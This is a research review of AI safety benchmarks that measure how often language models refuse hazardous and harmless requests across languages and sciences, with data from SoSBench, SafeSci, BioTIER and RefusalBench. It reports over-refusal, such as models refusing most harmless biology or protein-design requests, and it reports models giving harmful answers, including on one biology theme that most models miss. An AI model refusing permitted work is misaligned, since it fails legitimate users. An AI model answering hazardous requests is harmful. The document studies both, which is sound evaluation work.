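In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three small open-weight models from 2024 in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages that make up more than 1% of the collection, 78.9% in those that make up 0.1–1%, and 43.9% in those that make up less than 0.1%. In the last group, they refused 9.8% of harmless requests.

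The researchers then examined the models' internal activity to see whether the models had failed to register the harm or had registered it and answered anyway. They averaged the activity over harmful prompts (μ_H) and over harmless ones (μ_N), and took the direction from one average to the other:

v = (μ_H − μ_N) ÷ ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

Projecting the activity h(x) for a new prompt x onto this direction gives a harmfulness score, s(x) = h(x) · v. When Aziz and colleagues computed v from the ten best-covered languages, the scores still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in the low-resource languages. But harmful prompts scored lower there, so fewer reached the range in which the models usually refuse. In the terms used above, a seems to have held up fairly well while b fell.

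Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in models' responses in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a joint test by government AI institutes. In some languages, models gave a warning and then partial harmful instructions anyway. By contrast, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that prompts in low-resource languages are only weakly connected inside the model to the patterns that represent harm in English. Its evidence is correlational, and it uses English as its reference, whereas Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages, which may explain some of the disagreement.

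Among leading models, the safety gap between low-resource and high-resource languages has largely closed. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated an older multilingual test with 13 models, most of them from 2025 or 2026. The models gave unsafe replies to 24.5% of prompts in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). For models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap ranged from −0.5 to +2.8 percentage points. Three models from other developers had gaps of about 9 to 17 points, and the two largest gaps were in models with about 8 billion parameters.

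The low-resource languages in that test each have tens of millions of speakers, so the result may not extend to languages with fewer speakers. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark, reports refusal rates of about 90% in English and 35–55% in four West African languages. Vij and colleagues found a smaller difference. Across ten languages, the safety of two open-weight models stayed within about 10–15% of their English results.

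Experience with languages other than English gives some support to the idea that refusals can lag behind abilities and later catch up, but scientific fields differ in important ways. A translated request has an English equivalent that the model has probably learned to recognise as dangerous and refuse, and that recognition seems to survive translation. A hazard known only to a small research field has no equivalent in a well-covered field, so the model may never have learned to recognise it.

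This affects how easily developers can repair the problem. Aziz and colleagues used at most a few dozen examples per language to recalibrate the harm signal already present in the models. The gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests was about 34 points without recalibration and 54.5 points with it. Recalibration can't help much if there is no usable signal. Translation also lets developers produce safety examples in bulk, as *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) did for 60 languages with templates that generate matching harmful and harmless requests, but somebody who understands the field has to write the first example for an obscure scientific hazard.

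Models may also lose more general competence in a low-resource language than in a small scientific field. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) put the same harmful requests to four open-weight models in English and Somali. For three of the models, most of the Somali replies were off-topic, incoherent or otherwise impossible to classify as a refusal or an answer. Such replies are useless to anyone, even though they aren't refusals. A model answering an English question about an obscure field can be just as wrong but still write fluently, which makes the error harder to spot.

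### What a refusal rate leaves out

For both languages and scientific fields, it therefore matters how much help a person gets when a model doesn't refuse. The refusal rate can be a poor guide to this, as an invented example shows. Suppose testers send a model 100 hazardous requests in each of two fields. Field A is well covered in training, while field B has less text and fewer safety examples.

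| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the model answers | 15 | 60 |
| Refusal rate | 85% | 40% |
| Share of answers that are correct | 90% | 30% |
| Expected number of correct answers | 13.5 | 18 |

The model answers four times as often in field B as in field A but gives only a third more correct answers. A benchmark such as SoSBench, which counts answers that break a usage policy, would therefore show a much larger difference between the fields than a count of correct answers. If fewer than 22.5% of the answers in field B were correct, the model would give fewer correct answers there than in field A, even though it refuses less than half as often.

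The low refusal rate in field B still matters, because the risk from a low refusal rate in a field the model knows little about grows as the model learns more. Suppose the next version of the model refuses exactly as often but doubles its accuracy in field B to 60%. It would then give 36 correct answers, and the developer could not have detected the increase from the refusal rate. In field A, accuracy is already close to its maximum, so a better model could add at most 1.5 correct answers unless it also refused less.

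The number of correct answers is an imperfect measure too. In field B, 42 of the 60 answers are wrong, and a novice may be unable to pick out the 18 correct ones. An expert might recognise them quickly but would probably need less help. Some wrong answers could also contain a useful step, and some correct ones could just repeat textbook material.

To compare fields properly, testers need at least the refusal rate and the accuracy of the answers the model does give, measured on the same requests. They can estimate accuracy from harmless questions of similar difficulty, but only if the model is about as accurate on the hazardous ones. Otherwise they need specialists to grade the hazardous answers, and specialists are harder to find in smaller fields.

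## Do models refuse less in specialised scientific fields?

Several research groups have put hazardous requests from different sciences to the same models and compared the results. Refusal rates vary greatly between fields, but specialisation alone doesn't explain the variation. Biology as a whole is among the sciences where models refuse more reliably, and some of the worst results come from fields with enormous literatures, such as pharmacology. This suggests a shortage of safety examples more than a shortage of text, although none of the studies could examine the models' original training data.

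### How SoSBench works

*SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison. It is a benchmark of 3,000 hazardous prompts, with 500 each in chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. Jiang and colleagues first released it in May 2025 and presented it in 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference.

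The researchers wanted requests that an expert would recognise as harmful but a layperson would find unremarkable. They began with terms from regulations, standards and official classifications, including a US standard for labelling hazardous materials, lists of controlled drugs and international rules on transporting radioactive material. They looked up technical equivalents for some of the terms in scientific databases, so that recognising the subject would often take training. A language model then wrote harmful requests around the terms.

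Regulations provide an outside standard for which terms are hazardous, but not for which requests are. The biology terms come from general lists of infectious and parasitic diseases, and most questions about these diseases are harmless. Whether a prompt is dangerous depends on what the language model wrote around the term.

The benchmark's main measure is the policy violation rate (PVR). For a model M and a set of prompts D,

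PVR = (1 ÷ |D|) × Σ I(p, M(p))

where M(p) is the model's answer to prompt p, the sum covers every prompt in D, and I is 1 if the answer breaks the usage policy and 0 if it doesn't. A PVR of 0.2 means that the model broke the policy on a fifth of the prompts. Refusals count as safe, including those that add general safety advice. An answer that complies counts as a violation even if it is only partly correct, so a high PVR doesn't show that the answers would be useful to anyone.

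GPT-5 judges whether each answer breaks the policy. To check its judgements, the researchers labelled a set of answers from six models themselves, leaving out those they were unsure about. GPT-5 agreed with 85% of their labels. Its mistakes can't be spread evenly over safe and unsafe answers, because then it would wrongly flag 15% of safe answers, and even a model that refused everything would have a PVR of 0.15. Three models in the study scored lower. Still, judging errors could account for much of a very low PVR.

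### Results by field

GPT-5 had a PVR of 0.108 in biology, 0.122 in chemistry and 0.418 in pharmacology. With 500 prompts per field, chance could easily explain the difference between biology and chemistry, but not the difference between biology and pharmacology. Models with very different overall rates showed the same pattern. GPT-4.1 scored 0.374 in biology and 0.850 in pharmacology, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.146 and 0.288. Pharmacology was the worst field for 24 of the 26 general-purpose models.

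| Field | Earlier science benchmarks that cover it | PVR of GPT-5 | Average PVR of 26 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 3 | 0.122 | 0.42 |
| Physics | 1 | 0.104 | 0.44 |
| Biology | 3 | 0.108 | 0.46 |
| Psychology | 0 | 0.142 | 0.46 |
| Medicine | 1 | 0.332 | 0.56 |
| Pharmacology | 0 | 0.418 | 0.68 |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that models do worse in fields that earlier safety benchmarks covered less. In pharmacology, which has a vast literature, this would mean a shortage of safety data rather than scientific text. Developers use benchmarks to find weaknesses and sometimes to train models, so a field without a benchmark may get less attention in both testing and training.

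The results fit this explanation only in part. None of the three earlier science benchmarks in the researchers' comparison covers pharmacology or psychology, yet on average models did as well in psychology as in biology, which all three cover. Models did slightly better in physics, which only one covers, than in biology. Apart from pharmacology and medicine, results hardly differ between fields.

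Those two fields also cover medicines and health, which people constantly ask about. A developer who wants a model to be useful for such questions may accept more borderline answers. The prompts may also differ in how serious the harm is. Some of the pharmacology terms come from a US list of drugs with accepted medical uses and a low to moderate potential for abuse, while the chemistry terms come from the highest hazard ratings in the labelling standard. PVR weights every violation equally, and Jiang and colleagues leave a measure that accounts for severity to future work. GPT-5's high score in pharmacology could therefore reflect its developer's priorities as well as a failure to extend refusals to an unfamiliar field.

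### Are science-specialised models safer?

Jiang and colleagues tested six models with extra training in a science and found that they were no safer than general-purpose ones, even though expertise might help a model recognise danger and refuse more reliably. The safest of the six had an overall PVR of 0.593, worse than 17 of the 26 general-purpose models. BioMistral, the biomedical model that gained little knowledge of genes from its extra training, had the worst overall score of any model in the main comparisons, at 0.915.

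Jiang and colleagues suggest two reasons why specialised models might refuse less. Further training on scientific text can weaken refusals that a model has already learned, even if the text is harmless. Alternatively, the makers of a specialised model may start from one that has had no safety training and then add too little of it. The study doesn't test either explanation, because it doesn't compare the specialised models with the models they were built from.

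The specialised models also didn't do consistently better in their own subjects. The chemistry model did best in chemistry, but so did the general-purpose models on average. The biomedical model's score in biology was close to its overall score, and the psychology model did slightly worse in psychology than overall. These results give little support to the "capability–safety coupling" proposed by Gan and colleagues, in which knowledge of a field improves judgements about safety in it. However, the coupling concerns a model's ability to recognise danger, and a model can do so and still answer.

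The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the specialised models. Four of the six have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers chose the prompts by testing them on general-purpose models of about that size, so a small model would probably do badly on them whatever its speciality.

### Did models refuse, or did they not know?

In a pilot study of five models, Jiang and colleagues tried to determine whether safe answers to harmful prompts came from safety training or from ignorance. They took the technical terms from the prompts and asked each model, yes or no, whether it had the knowledge to answer harmless questions about them. They attributed a safe answer to safety training if the model said yes and to ignorance if it said no.

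Ignorance accounted for only a small share of the safe answers. This fits the evidence that leading models know a good deal about specialised subjects, but asking a model what it knows is a weak test. Models often answer confidently about things they don't know, so they may overstate their knowledge. A model could also know the basic facts about a substance and still be unable to carry out the harmful request. A stronger test would be to ask the models the harmless questions and grade their answers.

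### What the choice of prompts leaves out

Jiang and colleagues kept a prompt only if it drew a harmful answer from at least one of three small, weakly safeguarded models. This raises the rates by removing requests that all three models handled safely, so GPT-4.1's overall PVR of 0.503 doesn't mean that it would answer half of all hazardous science requests.

The selection could also distort the comparison between fields. If small models already refused biology requests more reliably than requests in other fields, it would have removed more of the easy biology prompts and left a harder set. Biology's real advantage in refusals would then be larger than it appears.

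The procedure may also have removed some obscure hazards that only specialists know. Jiang and colleagues reasoned that if none of the small models gave a harmful answer about a term, stronger models would probably refuse or lack the knowledge too. However, small models often attempt questions they can't answer correctly, so some obscure topics probably remain.

The benchmark includes GPT-4.1's ratings of how hard each prompt is to understand and to answer. These ratings could help test whether refusals weaken as hazards become more obscure.

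| Rating | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the prompt | 28.0% | 62.2% | 9.8% |
| Answering it | 8.9% | 34.3% | 56.8% |

Jiang and colleagues report these shares but not the violation rate at each level. If violations became more common as prompts in the same field became harder to understand, that would support the hypothesis more directly than a comparison between pharmacology and biology. By these ratings, only about 294 of the 3,000 prompts need professional or highly specialised knowledge to understand. Most use plain language, or technical terms that someone with some training in the field would know.

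Difficulty still isn't the same as rarity in training text. Jiang and colleagues didn't count how many training documents covered their terms, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia questions, so their results can't show whether refusals depend on the amount of text.

The largest group of prompts, at 37%, are requests for harmful writing, while 24% are requests for instructions. Under the judge's rules, an answer that promotes a harmful practice is a violation even if it contains no instructions. A model's violations in biology could therefore include misleading articles about a disease as well as dangerous laboratory advice, and the published rates don't separate them.

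The models are also old by now, with the newest dating from August 2025, and scores were already improving quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had an overall PVR of 0.503, while GPT-5 had 0.204 four months later. Newer systems still vary widely, at least in biology. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal rates from 1% to 62% on tasks with concealed hazards.

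### Openly harmful questions in the same fields

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) also uses SoSBench's biology and chemistry prompts, along with openly harmful questions about the same two sciences from another benchmark, SciKnowEval. The risk assessment covers 18 models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

In biology, the models refused an average of 73% of the openly harmful questions but only 45% of the SoSBench prompts. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 93.3% to 56.0%, and that of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 100% to 74.8%. The refusal rate was lower on SoSBench in 19 of the 21 results. This is consistent with models recognising familiar, blunt requests but missing more technical ones.

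In chemistry, the pattern was reversed. The models refused 19% of the openly harmful questions and 61% of the SoSBench prompts. GPT-4o refused 10.4% of the openly harmful questions and 76.4% of the SoSBench prompts. The refusal rate was higher on SoSBench in 20 of the 21 results.

The lab doesn't explain the reversal, but the reversal makes the biology result much weaker evidence about technical language. If technical wording were the main influence, it should have lowered refusals in chemistry too. The two sets of questions also differ in more than vocabulary, since different researchers wrote them and they ask for different things. The chemistry result also shows how much a field's apparent safety depends on the choice of questions. Models responded far less safely in chemistry than in biology on the openly harmful questions, but somewhat more safely in chemistry on the SoSBench prompts.

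In the assessment, models with similar knowledge refused at very different rates, so knowledge alone doesn't determine whether a model refuses. All the models scored between 72% and 88% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, above a baseline of 60.5% from two human experts, but their refusal rates on SoSBench's biology prompts ranged from 13% to 96%. This evidence compares different models, however, while the hypothesis is about how the same model behaves in different fields.

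The figures also show that SoSBench's selection procedure was not especially strict. Of the three small models that Jiang and colleagues used to select prompts, one refused 74% of the biology prompts in the lab's test and another refused 13%. Many prompts probably entered the benchmark because a single model answered them.

Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers models from 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025, reports similar results. Only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of SoSBench's biology prompts, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. In chemistry, 30% of the models refused more than 80% of the prompts. More recent figures of this kind are scarce. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the Shanghai assessment in February 2026 and tested newer models in five areas of risk, but not in biology or chemistry.

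### SafeSci and the problem of refusing too much

None of these comparisons shows whether models refuse the right questions, because a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. *SafeSci* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing questions from seven fields into two groups. Models should answer the "safety knowledge" questions, which cover subjects such as first aid and the safe storage of materials, and refuse the "safety risk" questions, which ask for help with something harmful. *SafeSci* tested 24 models, including several released in late 2025.

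The averages across the 24 models show large differences between fields.

| Field | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Materials science | 56% | 15% |
| Biology | 51% | 17% |
| Chemistry | 41% | 4% |
| Medicine | 29% | 4% |
| Physics | 20% | 24% |
| Engineering | 18% | 10% |
| Psychology | 12% | 3% |

As on SoSBench, models do fairly well in biology and worse in medicine. But psychology ranks last here, although models did as well in it as in biology on SoSBench, and physics has also dropped. A field's rank depends heavily on what researchers consider hazardous in it. Zhu and colleagues consulted scientists in several disciplines, who often disagreed about which questions were dangerous. The psychology questions come mainly from textbooks and concern subjects such as manipulation and coercive control. Students and victims of abuse have good reasons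 to ask about these subjects, so a developer might reasonably want a model to answer some of the questions.

In physics, the models refused harmless questions slightly more often than hazardous ones. Calculated from the averages, the measure of refusal selectivity from the first section is 1 − (24 ÷ 20) = −0.2. The models were cautious about some physics questions, but not specifically the ones that Zhu and colleagues considered hazardous. The labels may be part of the problem, because several topics in the harmless group, such as weaknesses in the transport of radioactive material, also sound sensitive.

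High refusal rates in biology can be just as misleading. GPT-5.2 refused 75% of hazardous biology questions and 13% of harmless ones, a selectivity of 0.83. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 87% of the hazardous questions but also 93% of the harmless ones, so its selectivity was about −0.07. Zhu and colleagues think such models associate certain biological terms with refusal. A broad filter in front of a model could produce the same result.

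The study also found that larger models in a family generally answered more of the harmless questions correctly but didn't refuse more of the hazardous ones, which is consistent with the idea that knowledge grows faster than caution. Llama 3.1's accuracy on the harmless questions was 57% with 8 billion parameters and 67% with 70 billion, while its refusals of hazardous ones went from 41% to 38%, a drop that may be chance. In SoSBench, the PVR fell steadily with size in one family of models but barely changed in another. Jiang and colleagues suggest that size makes models safer only if safety training keeps pace with the extra knowledge, much as Wei and colleagues had warned.

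### What happened when models received more safety examples

Zhu and colleagues also built a training set of 1.5 million examples and trained three small open-weight models further on it to show that the data improves safety. Because the number of hazardous examples varies greatly between fields, the results also offer a rough test of whether safety falls behind in fields with few safety examples. The gains below are averages for the three models.

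| Field | Hazardous examples in the training set | Change in hazardous questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 42,604 | +46 points |
| Materials science | 27,067 | +33 points |
| Biology | 25,827 | +46 points |
| Chemistry | 12,883 | +45 points |
| Psychology | 1,019 | −1 point |
| Physics | 960 | +13 points |
| Engineering | 45 | +7 points |

The four fields with more than 12,000 hazardous examples gained 33 to 46 points, while the three with about 1,000 or fewer gained little or nothing. Tens of thousands of refusal examples in medicine, biology and chemistry evidently did little to make the models more cautious in psychology. This is the most direct sign in these studies that refusal training in one science doesn't easily carry over to another.

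The comparison between fields is not a controlled experiment, because the fields differ in the kinds of questions they contain. The training and test questions for each field also follow the same designs, so a model with thousands of examples may have learned to recognise the form of the questions as well as the danger. One of the three models gained 37 points in physics from 960 examples that did almost nothing for the other two, so a small number can sometimes be enough. To isolate the effect of the number of examples, researchers would have to vary it within a single field and test the models on questions of a different design.

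Alongside these gains, the three models' accuracy on harmless biology questions fell by 14 to 33 points, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to more refusals. The models had learned to refuse biology questions without learning to distinguish well between hazardous and harmless ones.

### The same unevenness outside the natural sciences

Models also refuse unevenly outside science. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) tested five open-weight models on 20 scenarios in each of seven ethical domains: human trafficking, corruption, environmental crime, election manipulation, labour abuses, scientific fraud and surveillance. The models received each scenario in two versions, one asking them to analyse the harm and the other asking them to help cause it. One of the five, Google's Gemma 3, also scored all the answers, including its own.

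Bugaud counted a model as complying when it gave substantial harmful guidance. The compliance rate ranged from 14.7% for human trafficking to 85.7% for surveillance, with scientific fraud at 69.7%. Across the five models tested, the domain explained about 36% of the variation in the results, and the choice of model only 15%. Differences between scenarios within a domain explained another 26%, and the rest came from differences in how individual models responded to particular scenarios. These proportions would change with a different selection of models or domains, and Bugaud chose domains that he expected to differ.

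Bugaud used the two versions of each scenario to count the cases in which a model correctly identified the harm when asked to analyse it but gave harmful guidance when asked for help. These made up 4% of cases for human trafficking, 53% for scientific fraud and 79% for surveillance. The models could recognise nearly all the surveillance harms but seldom acted on that ability, so the problem seems to be a low b rather than a low a in the previous section's formula.

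In the analysis version, however, the model is told that there is a harm to find. A model that identifies the harm then might miss it when someone simply asks for help. The results show that the models had the knowledge to recognise the danger, but not that they noticed it when they complied.

Bugaud repeated the test on five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, accessed through a commercial programming assistant. Compliance was far lower, averaging 16% for scientific fraud, 9% for surveillance, about 4% each for labour abuses and environmental crime, and zero in the other three domains. The same two domains had the highest rates as before, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to small open-weight models. But the assistant adds its own instructions and possibly filters, so the results describe the whole product rather than the models alone. All the compliance on environmental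 crime also came from one model, and some of that model's scores are based on few scenarios.

Bugaud notes that the four domains with the lowest compliance in the open-weight models all have dedicated criminal laws and enforcement agencies in the United States. Criminal law covers labour abuses only partly, and mostly doesn't cover scientific fraud and surveillance. Models may have learned to refuse what the law clearly forbids. This alternative to the training data explanation is hard to test separately, because well-known crimes are also likely to appear more often in ordinary text and safety examples. Bugaud lists the amount of training data, the wording of requests, cultural prominence and bias in the judge as other possible causes, but tests none of them.

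The SoSBench results count against a simple version of the legal explanation. Models did worst in pharmacology, where the prompts concern drugs that governments control through official lists and enforcement agencies. They did considerably better in psychology, where much less criminal law applies. Legal status may matter for the kinds of wrongdoing that Bugaud studied, but it may not explain the differences between sciences.

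No person checked the scores in Bugaud's study, although a second language model agreed closely with the first about which answers complied. The study's seven hand-picked domains are also too few to establish a general cause, and none is a natural science.

### Is a shortage of text to blame?

A shortage of text probably doesn't explain the largest gaps in these studies, since there is extensive public writing on medicine, pharmacology, psychology and surveillance. A shortage of safety examples is more plausible, and SafeSci's training results support it, but differences in severity and in how often people have legitimate reasons to ask could produce similar gaps. Bugaud proposes comparing compliance in each domain with how often its terms appear in public text collections. Researchers could do the same for SoSBench's terms, ideally counting safety examples separately.

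Such a comparison would also need to use topics narrower than whole sciences. Biology includes some of the most heavily studied subjects in science and others with only a few hundred papers. A model could refuse reliably on well-known hazards and unreliably on obscure ones, yet still have a good average for biology. BioTIER, the refusal test by Marshall and colleagues, divides the field into narrower topics for this reason.

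## How evenly are hazardous topics covered within biology?

Refusals are very uneven within biology. In BioTIER, the refusal test by Marshall and colleagues, the four models that refused hazardous requests most often answered between half and five-sixths of the prompts on one hazardous theme, but only 2–4% of those on all the other hazardous themes combined.

### How BioTIER tests a model

Fifteen specialists with doctorates in subjects such as virology and microbiology wrote BioTIER's 542 prompts by hand. Other experts reviewed each prompt in three rounds and had to agree on it before it was included. The prompts fall into three tiers.

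| Tier | Prompts | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-risk topics | 249 | Refuse everyone |
| Dual-use research | 149 | Refuse the general public but help verified researchers |
| Harmless biology | 144 | Answer everyone |

The harmless tier includes 60 prompts on subjects close to dangerous ones, such as the general biology of viruses, and 84 on ordinary subjects, such as cell biology. The writers varied tone, length and directness so that a model couldn't do well just by reacting to alarming words.

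Between April and June 2026, Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up, and the models had no search tools. Three smaller models graded the replies that no filter had blocked, and all three agreed about 96% of the time. BioTIER's prompts are direct requests for hazardous information, whereas those in BioSecBench-Refusal, by Wintermute and colleagues, are research tasks with the hazard hidden inside.

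The grade is yes or no, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The prompts are all in English. A model that refuses a question asked on its own might still answer it in a long conversation.

Models correctly refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the hazardous prompts. Most answered more than 98% of the harmless ones.

### One theme that almost every model answers

The 398 hazardous prompts cover 29 themes. Marshall and colleagues counted a prompt as answered if the model refused it in no more than six of ten runs. By that count, the strictest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 14 hazardous prompts, six of them from one theme of about a dozen prompts. The next three models, all versions of Claude Opus, answered 20 to 24, with nine or ten from the same theme. This theme contains 3% of the hazardous prompts but accounted for 42–45% of those each model answered. Marshall and colleagues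 withhold its name for safety reasons. In 18 of the 29 themes, none of the four models answered any prompts.

All four models come from Anthropic and probably share much of their training data and filtering, so their results are closer to one piece of evidence than four. But OpenAI's GPT-5 also shows the gap, answering three-quarters of the prompts on the theme and about 27% of the other hazardous prompts. None of the 52 models refused more than half of the prompts on the theme, and 36 answered all of them. Many of those 36 add little evidence, because they answer most hazardous prompts on any subject. The gap appears only in models that refuse most of the other hazardous prompts.

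A dozen prompts is a small sample, and Marshall and colleagues noticed the theme only after seeing the results. But chance alone can hardly explain a difference between 2–4% and 50–83%, especially one that recurs in models from different developers.

### Why might models miss it?

The theme may be missing from the examples that developers use to train models and filters. Such an omission would produce a sharp drop in refusals on one topic in models that refuse nearly everything around it. This explanation also fits the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose tens of thousands of refusal examples in some sciences did little for psychology. Developers who draw on the same public lists of dangers could easily share an omission, and Marshall and colleagues warn that uniform approaches to safeguards could create such shared blind spots.

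Alternatively, developers may disagree that the theme is so dangerous. BioTIER's experts placed it in the tier that models should refuse for all users, but Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that such decisions involve judgement. Sudarshan and Righetti (2026) note in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that there is no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards are effective. A developer might have decided that the theme has too many legitimate uses to block, but that seems inconsistent with how the strictest models behave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused almost a quarter of the harmless prompts, so its developer doesn't seem to have kept refusals narrow to protect legitimate uses. It would be odd to make an exception for a theme that outside experts rank among the most dangerous.

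A third possibility is that models don't recognise the danger because the theme is rare in their training text. Of the ten hazardous prompts that every model refused, seven concerned agents on official control lists, compared with 44% of all hazardous prompts. This slightly suggests that familiarity matters, but with only ten prompts it could be luck. Marshall and colleagues didn't measure how much text exists on each theme, so nobody can yet compare refusals with rarity. If the theme is rare, the models' answers may also be poor, which BioTIER wouldn't show.

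Missing safety examples seem the most likely immediate cause, but it is unclear why they are missing. Developers may have left the theme out because they disagreed about it, or because so few people write about it that nobody thought of it. Asking developers whether their policies cover the theme would help explain the gap. So would asking the models to explain the theme's dangers, as Bugaud did with other harms, since a model that can explain them but answers anyway doesn't lack the knowledge.

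### Harmless questions meet uneven treatment too

The models that refused hazardous prompts most often also refused harmless ones most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% of prompts in the harmless tier and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. SecureBio attributes these refusals to the models misjudging prompts that border on dangerous subjects, rather than to a blanket refusal of biology.

The results by theme mostly support this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 23 of the 60 near-boundary prompts (38%) in at least seven of ten runs. It also refused 10 of the 84 ordinary prompts (12%), often enough for a biologist to notice. Three of those ten were among the six prompts on protein engineering. Six prompts are too few to establish much about protein engineering, but a second benchmark covers it in far more detail.

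### Changing only the target

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with designing proteins by computer. The requests form 47 sets of three. Within a set, the task stays the same and the target protein changes:

- In the benign version, the target is a human protein with no security concerns.
- In the borderline version, it comes from an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory or is on the World Health Organization's list of priority pathogens.
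- In the dual-use version, it comes from an organism that the US government specially regulates or that requires the highest containment, or it is a protein that a public database labels as a toxin.

This design avoids a problem with comparing whole fields, where the questions differ in many ways at once. If a model refuses one version and answers another, the target is probably the reason. The match isn't perfect, because the wording and suggested software also vary slightly in the set the paper prints. Scientists may also have written more about one target than another. Weidener and colleagues didn't measure this, so RefusalBench can't show whether a model is reacting to a target's danger or its unfamiliarity.

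Each model received each request five times, with a short instruction to act as a helpful research assistant. Three other models graded most of the replies. On average, the models refused 20.0% of the benign requests, 33.6% of the borderline ones and 41.8% of the dual-use ones, counting replies that evade the task as refusals. Refusal rates for individual models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across all 141 requests.

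Refusal rates depended on the kind of task as well as the target. With harmless human proteins, Anthropic's four models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Weidener and colleagues had ranked the eight kinds of task beforehand by how directly someone could act on the output, and refusals broadly followed that ranking (Kendall's τ = 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match).

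Anthropic's models refused every borderline request in seven of the eight kinds of task, but only 35% in the eighth. Weidener and colleagues can't tell whether this is an oversight or a deliberate judgement that the task is less dangerous. The same question applies to BioTIER's blind spot, and in both cases the answer depends on policies that outsiders can't see.

### Why refusal rates rank models wrongly

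An overall refusal rate adds useful refusals to harmful ones. Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, subtracts one from the other:

J = share of hazardous requests refused − share of benign requests refused

It equals 1 if a model refuses every hazardous request and no benign ones, and 0 if the model refuses both at the same rate, for example by refusing everything, nothing or a random half. It is negative if the model refuses benign requests more often.

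Two hypothetical models each receive 100 hazardous and 100 benign requests. Model P refuses 90 of the hazardous requests and 60 of the benign ones, so J = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Model Q refuses 75 hazardous and 5 benign requests, so J = 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70. Ranking by refusal rate puts P well ahead, because it refuses 75% of all requests and Q refuses only 40%. But 60 of P's 150 refusals are of benign requests, compared with 5 of Q's 80.

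The results of Weidener and colleagues show the same reversal in real models.

| Model | All requests refused | Dual-use refused | Benign refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 100.0% | 76.6% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 100.0% | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 87.7% | 57.9% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.79 |

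Kimi K2.6 refused the most requests of the 19 models but hardly distinguished between dangerous and harmless targets. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate and first by J. Claude Opus became stricter between versions 4.6 and 4.7 without becoming safer on this test. Version 4.7 consistently refused 23 more of the 141 requests, 21 of them benign, and answered none that version 4.6 had refused. It couldn't improve on the dual-use requests because version 4.6 already refused all of them.

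J subtracts one refusal rate from the other, while the refusal selectivity in the first section divides them. A model that refuses 2% of hazardous requests and no benign ones has a perfect selectivity of 1 but a J of 0.02. J is therefore the better warning sign when a model rarely refuses anything.

J still isn't a complete measure of safety. It weights the two kinds of error equally, although answering one hazardous request could matter far more than refusing one harmless request. It also doesn't account for how rare hazardous requests are, so the hypothetical filter in the first section would have a J of 0.98 even though it stopped ten harmless questions for every hazardous one.

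### Which requests should count as hazardous?

J is only as reliable as the division of requests into hazardous and benign, which is questionable in RefusalBench. In the table, dual-use requests count as hazardous, but Weidener and colleagues wrote them as legitimate research, such as designing a protein that binds to a toxin, which could be a step towards a treatment. A model that refused only requests with a harmful purpose and answered all legitimate research requests would therefore have a J of 0.

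The paper also reports a second J, based on 15 separate requests that ask for harmful improvements and have no medical or defensive purpose. Eight of the 19 models refused at least 95% of these, while three refused only one in 75 attempts. With these requests as the hazardous group, Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rises from 0.13 to 0.92, and the model moves from eighth place to second. It refused 96% of the plainly harmful requests but only 17% of the dual-use research. GPT-5.4 Mini's J falls from 0.38 to 0.06.

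Weidener and colleagues prefer the first version because telling apart requests that differ only in the target is harder. They have a point, because a malicious user can describe a project as research. However, the public leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, uses the second version and calls it the paper's headline measure. A model's J in the paper and its J on the leaderboard may therefore measure different abilities.

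The second version seems the better test of whether a model refuses the right things, but 15 requests built from templates are weak evidence. BioTIER avoids some of the difficulty by giving dual-use research its own tier and recommending that verified researchers have access. However, its headline score still counts a refusal in that tier as correct, because the scoring treats the user as a member of the public.

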